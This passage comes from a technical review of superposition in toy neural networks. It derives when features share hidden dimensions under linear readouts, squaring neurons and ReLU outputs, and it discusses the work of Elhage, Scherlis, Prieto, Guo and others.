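| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

As the features become sparser, the lower limit falls towards zero, but the upper one levels off at (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. At very high kurtosis, capacity becomes proportional to importance, so the feature's share is 3V/(5 + V), which reaches 1 at V = 2.5. Even a very unimportant feature can therefore get a small share when features are extremely sparse, but a feature 2.5 times as important as the others still has a dimension to itself.

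### The phase diagram and its critical point

Scherlis and colleagues plot a phase diagram showing how the capacity of the feature with importance V depends on V and the sparsity. On the dense side, the diagram has only two regions, ignored and dedicated, and the feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 where they meet, at V = 1. On the sparse side, a wedge of shared capacity separates these regions, and the capacity rises smoothly across it. The researchers also trained networks with six features and three neurons, and the capacities they measured followed the same overall pattern.

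The wedge begins at the critical point, k = 3 and V = 1. All six marginal-value curves are flat and equally high there, so every allocation that uses the full budget gives the same loss, whether any one feature is ignored, shared or dedicated.

Rearranging the expected loss shows why this happens at the Gaussian value:

E[L] = 2 ‖WᵀW − diag(v)‖² + (k − 3) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)²

Here diag(v) is the matrix with the importances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. At k = 3 only the first term remains. The best solution is then the matrix of rank m closest to diag(v), which keeps the m largest importances and drops the others. If all the importances are equal, any m perpendicular directions work equally well, including directions that mix features.

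The second term breaks this tie. It squares each feature's error separately, so for a given total error, the sum of squares is smaller when the error is spread evenly over many features. When k is above 3, the term adds to the loss, so an even spread gives the lowest loss. When k is below 3, the term reduces the loss, and the reduction is largest when the error is concentrated on a few features that the network does not represent at all.

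The diagram resembles that of a physical substance in which a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point, beyond which the changes are gradual. Scherlis and colleagues don't take the analogy far. Their solution consists of separate formulas that join at the edges of the wedge, and they are unsure whether it has any equivalent of the scaling laws that physicists find near critical points.

These results describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach, as Shi and colleagues note. For Gaussian inputs, training provably reaches it in one closely related case. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies a network of squaring neurons that must learn a weighted sum of squares along unknown perpendicular directions. It assumes that the importances decline as a power law and the number of inputs is very large. Under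 an idealised form of gradient descent, a network with too few neurons learns the directions one after another, starting with the most important, and the time each one takes is inversely proportional to its importance. Learning stops when the neurons run out, and the remaining loss comes from the directions the network never learned. This is the all-or-nothing allocation predicted for k = 3. When the importances are equal, Ben Arous and colleagues have to measure progress on the whole learned subspace, because symmetry leaves the choice of individual directions open. For k above 3, the support for the formula comes from Scherlis and colleagues' trained networks, which are much smaller.

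### Squared error can produce sharing

This quadratic network has no ReLU at its output and uses squared error, but it shares dimensions among features when they are sparse. The linear autoencoder never did this with the same loss, so squared error alone doesn't determine whether features share dimensions. The quadratic network's output contains squares of the features, so its squared error contains fourth powers, which make the loss depend on sparsity.

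The single output makes the task easier than reconstruction in one respect, because it doesn't have to show which feature was active. If two features both have importance 1, the target is 4 whether the first one equals 2 or the second one does. Overlaps enter the loss only as squares, so their signs don't matter. A neuron that computes (x_1 + x_2)² has the same expected loss as one that computes (x_1 − x_2)². In the first case, the two features have identical embedding vectors. No decoder could recover them separately, so they share a dimension without being in superposition. The quadratic model is good evidence about when sharing a neuron helps a computation, but weaker evidence about when a network will store features so that later layers can retrieve them.

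As in the autoencoder, rotating the hidden space leaves the output unchanged, so minimizing the loss doesn't force a feature with its own dimension to align with a single neuron. Polysemantic neurons are unavoidable only when features share dimensions.

The derivation also works when each feature i has its own kurtosis k_i in place of the shared k, as long as every feature still has mean 0 and variance 1. A sparse feature can then have diminishing returns while a dense one in the same network has increasing returns. Sparsity doesn't affect the marginal value of capacity at C = 1, which is 2v_i² for both, but it raises the marginal value near C = 0. Of two equally unimportant features, the sparser one is therefore more likely to receive some capacity.

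The assumptions that the features have mean zero and are independent are harder to relax. If the features had a non-zero mean, as they do in the original autoencoder, x_i x_j and x_i x_l would be correlated because both contain x_i. The loss would then depend on products of different overlaps as well as on their squares, so it could no longer be calculated from capacities and lengths alone.

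## Squared error with a linear readout does not favour sharing

In the quadratic network, squared error led to sharing because the output contained squares of the features. When the output is a linear function of the hidden layer, the expected squared error depends only on the averages of the features and of their pairwise products. Sharing then does not change the loss if the features are uncorrelated and equally important.

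### One active feature at a time

The proof is shortest when exactly one feature is active on each input, always with the value 1, and all features are active equally often. There are then only n possible inputs, and input i produces the hidden vector W_i. The readout can be any n × m matrix V, not necessarily Wᵀ, and has no bias. Side by side, the outputs for the n inputs form the matrix VW. A perfect network would produce the identity matrix, written I without a subscript, so the total squared error over the n inputs is

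‖I − VW‖²

Row i of V affects only output i, so finding the best V means solving a separate least-squares problem for each row. If the embedding vectors span all m dimensions, the solution is the pseudoinverse of W:

V = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

The outputs are then P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W. This matrix equals its own transpose and its own square, which makes it a perpendicular projection, and the same is true of I − P. The i-th diagonal entry of P is the leverage h_i. When feature i is active, the errors are the entries of column i of I − P. Their squares add up to the i-th diagonal entry of (I − P)², which equals I − P. The squared error for that input is therefore

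1 − h_i

The leverages always add up to m, so the total is n − m for every embedding that spans the hidden space.

Each error consists of lost signal and interference. The active feature's own output is h_i instead of 1, which contributes (1 − h_i)² to the error, and the false signals in the other outputs contribute h_i(1 − h_i). More leverage means less lost signal, and the two parts add up to 1 − h_i.

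For three features in two dimensions the total should be 1:

| Arrangement | Leverages | Squared errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Two dedicated, one ignored | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| One dedicated, two on a single axis | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| e1, e2 and (e1 + e2)/√2 | 3/4, 3/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1 |

In the triangle, the active feature's output is 2/3 and the other two are −1/3, so each output is off by 1/3 and the squared errors add up to 1/3. Two features that point in opposite directions on one axis give outputs of 1/2 and −1/2. If they have the same vector, both outputs are 1/2. The squared error is 1/2 either way, even though no decoder could distinguish two features with the same vector.

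The original autoencoder has less freedom, because its readout has to be Wᵀ. This is the best readout only if the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. A triangle of unit vectors doesn't meet this condition, and its total error is 1.5. Shortening the vectors to a squared length of 2/3 lowers the error to 1. Every full-rank W can be reshaped to meet the condition without changing any leverage, so a tied network has the same choice of allocations. *σ-PCA* (2023) points out that the loss of a tied linear autoencoder naturally enforces perpendicular rows of length 1, so training does this reshaping by itself.

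### "Never optimal" or only tied

Importance fits into the same calculation. Since each output has its own row of V, weighting the outputs by importance doesn't change the best readout. The squared error of output i, added up over the n inputs, is again 1 − h_i, so the loss is

L = Σ_i I_i (1 − h_i)

If we measure capacity by leverage, the marginal value of capacity for feature i is I_i regardless of how much it already has, so its marginal value curve is flat. When all features are equally important, their curves have the same height, as at the critical point of the quadratic network, and every allocation that uses all the dimensions is equally good. If their importances differ, the m most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none.

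With importances of 1, 1 and 0.7, for instance, the triangle has a loss of 0.9. Giving each of the first two features its own dimension lowers it to 0.7. Features can share a dimension without raising the loss only if their importances are exactly tied at the cutoff. With importances of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, the first feature gets its own dimension, and the other two can split the remaining one in any proportion.

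This reconciles two statements that seem to conflict. Elhage and colleagues write that superposition is "never optimal in a linear model". In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil find that it does exactly as well as the alternatives. Elhage and colleagues describe the linear model's loss as a competition between feature benefit and interference. For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss of the tied network is

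Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_i (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their vectors overlap. With equal importances, two dedicated features and an ignored one give a loss of 1 + 0. The triangle, whose vectors have squared length 2/3, gives 1/3 + 2/3. The total is the same because the triangle increases the second sum by exactly as much as it reduces the first.

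Elhage and colleagues are therefore right that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Their claim that doing so is "never optimal" is true of their experiment, where the importances were unequal, but false for equal importances. They nearly say this themselves when they remark that, for dense, equally important features, nothing singles out the individual features and the model represents arbitrary directions.

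### The argument in the forum post

Linda and Phil reached the tie by comparing particular codes. Their features are 0 or 1, and exactly z of them are active at a time. The hidden layer can be any function of the input, but the readout must be linear. For z = 1, this setup is no more general than the setting above, because a matrix W can assign any hidden vector to each of the n possible inputs.

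They start with two codes that involve no superposition. One gives each neuron a single feature and ignores the remaining n − m. The active feature is an ignored one with probability 1 − m/n, and the squared error is then 1, so the average error is 1 − m/n. The other code assigns every feature to one neuron, so that each neuron serves n/m features with identical vectors. If the readout outputs r for every feature on the active neuron, the average error is

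(1 − r)² + (n/m − 1)r²

The best r is m/n, which again gives 1 − m/n.

For superposition they use random unit vectors and read each feature out along its own vector, multiplied by a scale r that is the same for all features. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages 1/m, so the average error is

(1 − r)² + r²(n − 1)/m

This error is smallest at r = m/(m + n − 1), where it equals 1 − m/(m + n − 1). That is higher than the error of the other two codes. With 200 features in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

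A larger case shows why this code barely reduces squared error. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and r set to 1, the active feature's output is 1 and a typical false signal is only about 0.03, so the active feature would be easy to pick out. But the squares of the 9,999 false signals add up to about 10, while a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The best r is therefore about 0.09, which removes most of the true signal as well as most of the false signal.

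Linda and Phil then tried the most symmetrical arrangements, the triangle (three features in two dimensions) and the tetrahedron (four in three). These matched the other codes exactly, with errors of 1/3 and 1/4. They conjectured that for z = 1, with the numbers of features and hidden dimensions fixed, all embeddings have the same error if they use every hidden dimension and the best readout for each feature. Their only proof was by the AI model Opus, and they hadn't examined it closely enough to trust it. The projection argument above proves the conjecture.

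The shared scale, which Linda and Phil suspected, is only part of the reason the random code looked worse. They reasoned that a feature with close neighbours should have a smaller r than an isolated one. If each feature has its own best scale but its readout still points along W_i, its error is 1 − C_i, and the total is n minus the total capacity. The pseudoinverse also turns each readout away from crowded directions, which lowers the error to 1 − h_i. For the vectors e1, e2 and (e1 + e2)/√2, the total error is 1.2 with a shared scale, about 1.17 with separate scales and 1 with the pseudoinverse. In a large random code, nearly all features have the same capacity, so separate scales would hardly help, and almost all of the difference comes from turning the readouts.

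### Several active features and principal components

For inputs with more than one active feature, the average squared error is

E‖x − VWx‖² = tr[(I − VW) M (I − VW)ᵀ], where M = E[xxᵀ]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The data enters only through M, the matrix of average products x_i x_j. Higher moments don't appear, including the kurtosis, which determined whether sharing was favoured in the quadratic network.

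Minimising this expression leads to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most. The best VW projects the input onto the m eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and the remaining loss is the sum of the other n − m eigenvalues. If the readout has a bias, the covariance matrix replaces M.

Independent features with equal variance σ² have covariance matrix σ²I, whose eigenvalues are all equal. Every m-dimensional subspace therefore gives the same lowest loss, (n − m)σ², whether or not features share dimensions. The original autoencoder's data meet these conditions when all features are equally important. Making the features sparser changes the loss but not which codes are best.

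Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, derive the same limit for tied networks and features distributed symmetrically around zero. Compared with a network that always outputs zero, the linear autoencoder lowers the loss by an amount proportional to

tr(2A − A²) = Σ_i (2λ_i − λ_i²)

where A = WᵀW and the λ_i are its eigenvalues. At most m of these are non-zero, and none can contribute more than 1, so the sum is at most m. It reaches m whenever A is a projection onto m dimensions, whether or not the columns of W overlap. They use this as a baseline for nonlinear outputs. If the output function is t³ instead, and the features are numerous and sparse enough, overlapping codes can lower the loss by an amount of order pm³, compared with pm for the linear network.

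If exactly z features with value 1 are active each time, the features are not quite uncorrelated, because one being active makes the others slightly less likely. The matrix becomes

M = αI + β11ᵀ

with α = z(n − z)/(n(n − 1)) and β = z(z − 1)/(n(n − 1)), where 1 in bold use would be the all-ones vector and 11ᵀ is the matrix with every entry equal to 1. The eigenvalue along the all-ones direction is z²/n, and all the others equal α. For z above 1 the first is larger, so the best code must include the all-ones direction, which amounts to a count of the active features. The choice of the other m − 1 directions makes no difference.

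With n = 5, m = 2 and z = 2, the lowest possible loss is 0.9. Giving two features a neuron each and ignoring the other three results in a loss of 1.2 if the ignored outputs are always zero, or 1.08 with the best linear readout. The code that assigns every feature to one of the two neurons reaches 0.9, because the two neurons sum to the number of active features. Any code that gives feature i the vector (1, t_i) also reaches 0.9, as long as the t_i are not all equal. Linda and Phil also expected small differences between codes when z is above 1.

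The advantage of the all-ones direction comes from leaving out the bias. The count is always z, so a bias can supply it without using a hidden dimension. With a bias and the best readout, the new minimum in this example is 0.6. Two dedicated features reach it, as does every other embedding that doesn't waste a dimension on the count.

### What decides between tied codes

In the tied network with one active feature at a time, many codes have the same loss, and the starting weights determine which one a trained network ends up with. The gradient of the loss is proportional to (WWᵀ − I)W, so each step of gradient descent on the full data multiplies W from the left by an m × m matrix. This changes the lengths and angles of the embedding vectors but normally leaves every leverage unchanged. A network with random starting weights therefore ends with its features sharing dimensions in random proportions.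 This fits Linda and Phil's caveat that random starting weights can sometimes produce something like superposition. It also fits their training runs, in which squared error gave no consistent arrangement.

The starting weights can matter even when the data does favour some directions. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that, if the starting weights are large enough, tied networks with narrow hidden layers can get stuck in directions along which the data doesn't vary. In the formula above, an eigenvalue λ contributes 2λ − λ², which is negative when λ is greater than 2. Turning a direction with such an eigenvalue slightly towards one along which the data varies raises the loss, and reducing λ has no effect on the loss as long as the data doesn't vary along the original direction.

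With separate input and output weights, the loss doesn't even determine how far the embedding vectors overlap, because replacing W by GW and V by VG⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible m × m matrix G (*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, 2019). This can turn a triangle into the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose leverages are still 2/3 each but whose capacities are 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. An L2 penalty on the weights, which adds their squares to the loss, removes much of this freedom. It still doesn't favour one allocation over another, because the smallest penalty for a given VW depends only on that matrix's singular values, which are the same for every projection onto m dimensions.

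Linda came across the problem while training networks to run more small circuits than they had hidden neurons, with noise added to the input. Linda expected a compromise, because spreading each circuit over many neurons would help keep the circuits apart, while using few neurons would let less noise through. Instead, the networks used close to as few neurons per circuit as they could. This is what we would expect if squared error gave no reward for superposition, since even a mild pressure from noise would then determine how many neurons each circuit used. The noise must have acted through the layers that did the computing, though, because in a plain linear autoencoder, independent noise of equal strength on every input adds the same error to all the tied codes.

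### Correlated features

The tie also limits what a linear readout can recover. Because the leverages add up to m, a linear readout from 100 dimensions can recover 95 per cent of the variance in each of at most 105 uncorrelated features of equal variance. This limit does not apply to correlated features.

Squared error with a linear readout does favour sharing in the earlier example of three features, exactly two of which are active each time, in a tied network with two hidden dimensions and a bias. Relative to their averages of 2/3, the active features have the value 1/3 and the inactive one has −2/3, so the three values always add up to zero. The triangle code multiplies each of these values by 2/3 and adds −1/3 times each of the other two. For an active feature this gives a signal of 2/9 and interference of 1/9, which add up to the correct value of 1/3. The triangle code reconstructs every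 input perfectly, while dedicating the dimensions to two of the features leaves an error of 2/9, the variance of the third.

Prieto and colleagues give a general condition for this. If the data, measured from its average, varies in no more than m independent directions (rank(Σ) ≤ m, where Σ is the covariance matrix), then the best projection P reconstructs it exactly. The interference in output i must then equal

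(1 − P_ii) x_i

where x_i is measured from its average. It supplies precisely the part of the signal that the feature's own embedding vector leaves out. For a feature at its average value, the interference from the others cancels. Prieto and colleagues conclude that PCA can itself be seen as a form of superposition. But a code of this kind doesn't pack more independent information into the hidden layer than it has dimensions. The data has n named features and at most m independent quantities.

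Their experiment used twelve features that stood for the months of the year. To generate an input, they picked a month, added a little noise to its position on a circle, and switched each feature on at random, with a higher probability for features closer to that position. Neighbouring months therefore tended to be active together. They trained tied autoencoders of different widths m on this data. The linear ones learned the top m principal components and arranged all twelve features according to the circular pattern. If the features had been independent and unequally important, these models would have dedicated one dimension to each of m features. Autoencoders with an output ReLU also learned the circular pattern when m was below 6.

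For m = 2, the symmetry of the circle determines the code. The entry of WᵀW for two months is 1/6 times the cosine of the angle between them. January raises its own output by only 0.17, but December and February add 0.14 each, for a total of about 0.46. July, on the opposite side, lowers January's output by 0.17. The reconstruction isn't exact because chance also affects which months are switched on, so the data meets the rank condition only approximately.

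Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated features, but grouped them in pairs. According to Prieto and colleagues, all the principal components of that data carried significant variance. PCA then keeps what the two features in a pair have in common and drops the difference between them, so they become indistinguishable.

Prieto and colleagues also found helpful interference in their word-occurrence autoencoders, although these had an output ReLU. The networks stored 10,000 words from Wikipedia text. When "Christmas" was the only input word, one network reconstructed it at about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. A separately trained linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of the variance of the twelve months, although no two of their vectors were perpendicular. The decoder result is weaker evidence,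 because a free linear readout can isolate overlapping vectors without help from correlations, provided each has a leverage close to 1.

Codes of this kind also need smaller weights. The squared entries of W add up to m for a projection onto m dimensions, but to about the number of represented features for a code that gives each of those features a vector of length about 1. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, should therefore favour the projection. In the word-occurrence networks, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

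## What a ReLU at the output changes

With a linear readout, false signals of −1/2 and +1/2 add equally to the squared error. An output ReLU replaces the −1/2 with zero, the correct output for an inactive feature, but leaves the +1/2 unchanged. Codes with equal loss under the linear readout can therefore have different losses with the ReLU, although training still minimises squared error.

### The loss with one active feature

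Elhage and colleagues sort the possible inputs by how many features are active. With n independent features, each active with probability p, the expected loss is

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L_2 + …

Here L_z is the loss summed over every choice of z active features and averaged over their sizes. When no features are active, the output for feature i is ReLU(b_i) and should be zero, so L_0 penalises only positive biases.

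The next term shows what the ReLU does. Suppose the biases are zero and only feature i is active, with size x. Its own output is ‖W_i‖² x, and the output for any other feature j is ReLU(W_i · W_j) x. If sizes are uniform between 0 and 1, x² averages 1/3, which gives

L_1 = (1/3) [ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j)² ]

With a linear readout, the second sum would contain (W_i · W_j)² whatever the sign of the overlap. The ReLU leaves only the positive overlaps, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. For features of size 1, the triangle of unit vectors has a total error of zero with the ReLU, compared with 1.5 for the tied linear readout and at least 1 for any linear readout.

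A model can store at most two features per dimension this way, because at most 2m non-zero vectors fit into m dimensions if none of their dot products is positive. Antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes reach that number. If the model stores more features, some pairs must have a positive dot product.

L_1 is a good guide to the whole loss only if inputs with several active features are rare. The ratio of inputs with two active features to inputs with one is (n − 1)p/(2(1 − p)). For 20 features, this is about 0.1 at p = 0.01 but above 1 at p = 0.1. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, where about 50 of 10,000 features are active at a time, inputs with a single active feature practically never occur. But Elhage and colleagues point out that most combinations of active features don't interfere if each feature overlaps with only a few others. A feature in an antipodal pair is subject to interference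 only when its partner is active too, however many other features the network stores.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two independent features share one dimension with W = [1, −1]. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The hidden value is h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x_1, x_2 | Probability | h | Outputs | Squared error |
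|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Each feature has an average error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of its variance that the output recovers is

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This rises from 0.57 at p = 0.3 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, while the value for the best linear readout stays at 1/2, which is each feature's capacity.

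With the ReLU, the two features still have a capacity of 1/2 each, which adds up to the one available dimension, but the network can recover more of each feature from that capacity. With linear readouts from m dimensions, the R² values of uncorrelated features add up to at most m. Here they add up to nearly 2 from a single dimension, because half a dimension is almost enough to recover a sparse feature. Giving a feature the other half would improve its recovery very little, which is an extreme case of diminishing returns.

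Whether sharing beats giving one feature the whole dimension depends on p. Shi and colleagues compare the shared code's total error, 2p², with an error of p for a network that stores the first feature and always outputs zero for the second. Sharing wins below p = 1/2. As they note, the comparison isn't quite fair, because a bias equal to the second feature's average would lower p to p(1 − p). That moves the threshold down to 1/3. But the shared code can use a bias as well. When h = 0, the chance that both features are active is

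b = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

With this bias and a squared length of 1 − b for both vectors, the outputs are still exactly right when one feature is active, and they equal b when h = 0. The total error becomes 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is smaller than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2. The threshold is therefore 1/2 again when each side of the comparison uses its best bias.

For the original data, with sizes uniform between 0 and 1, the pair again makes errors only when both features are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two sizes, for a total error of p²/3. Dropping one feature gives an error equal to its variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing therefore gives a lower error when p is below 4/7, even without a bias.

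Guo and colleagues use the same comparison to rule out codes without overlap. They start with any network that gives m features a dimension each and ignores the rest, then place one ignored feature opposite a stored one. This removes loss of order p and adds loss of order p², so the original code can't be optimal if the features are independent and sparse enough.

Sharing can still beat dropping either feature when the two differ greatly in importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second V, this holds as long as V lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p). That range runs from 0.06 to 17.5 at p = 0.1, and from 0.005 to almost 200 at p = 0.01. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, varying V from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. They found the same three outcomes, with abrupt changes between them, in the trained networks and in closed-form losses for the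 three codes.

Shi and colleagues describe another candidate besides those three codes, from a comment by Tom McGrath published with the original paper. McGrath calculated the exact loss of the network without a bias. When both features are dense and important, their weights can align at about 1/√2 with the same sign, so both outputs are the average of the two features. This average is a tolerable guess for dense features, but it doesn't show which of the two was active.

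### What the bias does

A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, but it also lowers the output for the active feature. Elhage and colleagues found that longer embedding vectors compensated for this in their networks.

If every active feature has size 1, the correction can be exact. Suppose the angle between any two embedding vectors is at least θ, where θ is at most 90 degrees. Choose

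‖W_i‖² = 1/(1 − cos θ), b_i = −cos θ/(1 − cos θ)

When only feature i is active, its own output is the sum of these two numbers, which is 1. For any other feature, the interference is at most cos θ/(1 − cos θ), so the bias brings it to zero or below and the ReLU outputs zero, which leaves no single-feature error.

In a pentagon, the smallest angle between vectors is 72 degrees, which gives a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. A hundred vectors can be spaced 3.6 degrees apart in a plane, with a squared length of 507 and a bias of −506. Two dimensions would be enough for any number of features if only one were active at a time and its size never varied.

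Neither condition holds in the original data. In the pentagon above, an active feature of size x gives an output of 1.45x − 0.45, which is correct at x = 1 but falls to 0.28 at x = 0.5 and is zero for anything below 0.31. In general, the output is zero for any feature smaller than cos θ, which is 0.998 with a hundred directions.

When sizes vary, the bias therefore has to balance two kinds of error. For one active feature in a pentagon, with its size uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared errors are:

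| Squared length | Bias | Error on the active feature | Error on the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 1.45 | −0.45 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

The error in the last row is close to the lowest possible, and far below the 0.333 that comes from always outputting zero. It is still above zero, whereas an antipodal pair reproduces a lone active feature perfectly at any size. The pentagon makes some error whenever any feature is active, so its expected error is of order p, instead of p² for the antipodal pair.

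In large networks, the same compromise accounts for much of the loss. Guo and colleagues treat the interference reaching each output as Gaussian noise and place the bias some number of standard deviations below zero. Longer embedding vectors could completely undo the resulting shift if all active features had the same size, but when sizes vary, an error proportional to their variance remains. Minimising their approximate loss for 50 active features out of 10,000 puts the bias about 2.4 standard deviations below zero. At that setting, the bias's distortion of active features makes up about half of the total loss, interference on active features makes up a little over a third, and interference that leaks through on inactive features makes up the rest.

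A network trained by Cowsik and colleagues has the expected form. With 512 features and p = 0.045, the product of its output and input matrices has diagonal entries of about 1.29, and its biases are about −0.18. Without interference, the network outputs 1.11 for a feature of size 1, 0.62 for a feature of size 0.62, and 0 for any feature below 0.14.

The ReLU also affects the biases of ignored features. In the linear autoencoder, the bias of an ignored feature settles at the feature's average. Guo and colleagues found that in their trained ReLU networks it typically ended up negative. Once an output is zero for every input, a small change in its bias doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent can't correct it. The extra loss from outputting zero instead of the average is of order p², which hardly matters for sparse features.

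### Several active features

The pentagon can fail when two features are active, even if both have size 1. If they are neighbours, each raises the other's output from 1 to 1.45. If they are not neighbours, their embedding vectors point largely in opposite directions, so both outputs are zero, while the inactive feature between them gets an output of 0.45. With a hundred directions in the plane, two active neighbours each produce an output of about 507 instead of 1. Packing more and more features into two dimensions therefore helps only if features almost never occur together.

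More dimensions help because many vectors can then be nearly perpendicular. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider features that are 0 or 1, and require only that a ReLU with a negative bias give a non-zero output for exactly the active features. If the active features are random and the embedding vectors are spread evenly enough, this works with high probability for up to about m/log n active features on average. Making it work for every possible set of active features is harder, and they guarantee it only up to order √m active features for random Gaussian vectors and for the most evenly spread arrangements, with an extra logarithmic factor in the Gaussian case.

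Squared error gives a similar scale. Guo and colleagues estimate that the network represents all its features once m exceeds a multiple of E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features.

A network with an output ReLU doesn't have to store features in this way. In the twelve-month autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, the ReLU networks kept the circular arrangement below six hidden dimensions. At six, they switched to antipodal pairs of months that tend not to occur together. Six dimensions are exactly enough to pair up all twelve months, which fits the limit of 2m. With twelve dimensions, each month had its own dimension.

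### Other output functions

Scherlis and colleagues compared three nonlinear functions: squaring, the ReLU, and the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that many language models use. They tested each function in their own network, which sums its neurons' outputs into a single number, and in the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. In every case they varied the sparsity and the importance of one feature and plotted that feature's capacity.

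In their own network, the ReLU and GELU diagrams had the same general shape as the one for squaring, with a wedge of shared capacity on the sparse side. This gives some support to the formulas derived from squaring, but changing the function in the neurons also changed it in the target, so each network had a different task.

In the autoencoder's diagrams, capacity no longer rose smoothly through the shared region but stayed close to 1/2 over a large part of it, which Scherlis and colleagues attribute to antipodal pairs. The shared region was also wider. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions, or in the researchers' own network.

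The limit of 2m may explain the ReLU version. In three dimensions, giving the important feature its own dimension leaves two dimensions for the other five features, but only four can fit there without positive overlap. The network would have to ignore one feature or accept errors on inputs with a single active feature, and either would add a loss of order p. Keeping the important feature in a pair adds only order p² to its loss. In five dimensions, the other five features can fit in the remaining four dimensions by forming a single pair, so the important feature can have its own dimension without adding a loss of order p.

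Scherlis and colleagues don't separate the effect of the output function from that of the architecture. The mathematics suggests that a useful output function has to shrink the small false signals that overlap produces. A ReLU with a negative bias sets everything below a threshold to zero. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner show that cutting off negative values isn't essential. Their features are symmetric around zero, so a negative output is as likely to be correct as a positive one. They use odd powers such as t³, which reduces a false signal of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a true signal of 1 unchanged.

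Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that the cube achieves a gain of order pm³ over always outputting zero when n is above m³ and p is below 1/m³. For denser data they guarantee only a gain of order mp^(1/3). For a broad class of size distributions, the gain is at most proportional to m, whatever the output function. A code without overlap gains an amount of order pm, so under those conditions no output function can improve on it by more than a factor of order 1/p. In simulations with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, the gain followed the predicted line for very sparse data, but the results were unclear for denser data. The proof for the cube uses a highly structured set of vectors, which they doubt gradient descent would find.

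Tanh, by contrast, is odd but nearly linear around zero, so it barely suppresses small signals. In the 2023 student project *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, autoencoders with a tanh output behaved almost like linear ones and kept only the most important features. This fits the explanation, but the project mostly describes plots from small networks.

No activation function is best for every kind of data. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) compares activation functions on data containing a direction that PCA misses. In one experiment, the tanh and sigmoid autoencoders partly recovered that direction, while the linear and ReLU ones did not. The problem has no sparse features competing for dimensions, so the result isn't direct evidence about superposition.

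### How much a better function could gain

Cowsik and colleagues put a limit on how much any other function applied separately to each output could improve on the ReLU. They assume very many features, all with the same statistics, and Gaussian interference at each output. They also assume the data is sparse enough that the hidden layer is much wider than the number of active features.

When a feature of size u is active, its output function receives only the sum u + ν, where ν is the interference. The variance of ν is at least

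(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

because n vectors in m dimensions can't overlap any less on average. The best possible function returns the average value of u given the sum, and this still leaves an error proportional to the variance of ν. Since a feature is active with probability p, the loss per feature is at least of order p²n/m. The same floor applies even if some added mechanism identifies the active features perfectly and sets all the other outputs to zero. Most of the remaining error lies in how large the active features are, and filtering can't correct that.

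The ReLU comes close to this floor. Cowsik and colleagues prove that its loss is at most of order (p²n/m) log(1/p). They state in their abstract that another function could reduce the loss by at most a constant factor, but the two bounds allow a reduction by a factor that grows like log(1/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01. The logarithm comes from the bias, which has to be more negative for sparser data and so distorts active features more. A function that outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged would avoid this distortion and might remove the logarithm. The possible gain is modest. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the approximation of Guo and colleagues puts the ReLU's loss at about 2.8 times the floor.

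The floor exists because each output depends on only one number. A decoder that uses the whole hidden vector at once can do better, because the interference is determined by the other active features, which the decoder can work out at the same time. Shi and colleagues cite results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, showing that such a decoder exactly recovers every input with at most z active features. This requires suitable embedding vectors and a width of order z log(n/z). The decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer with a ReLU can't do.

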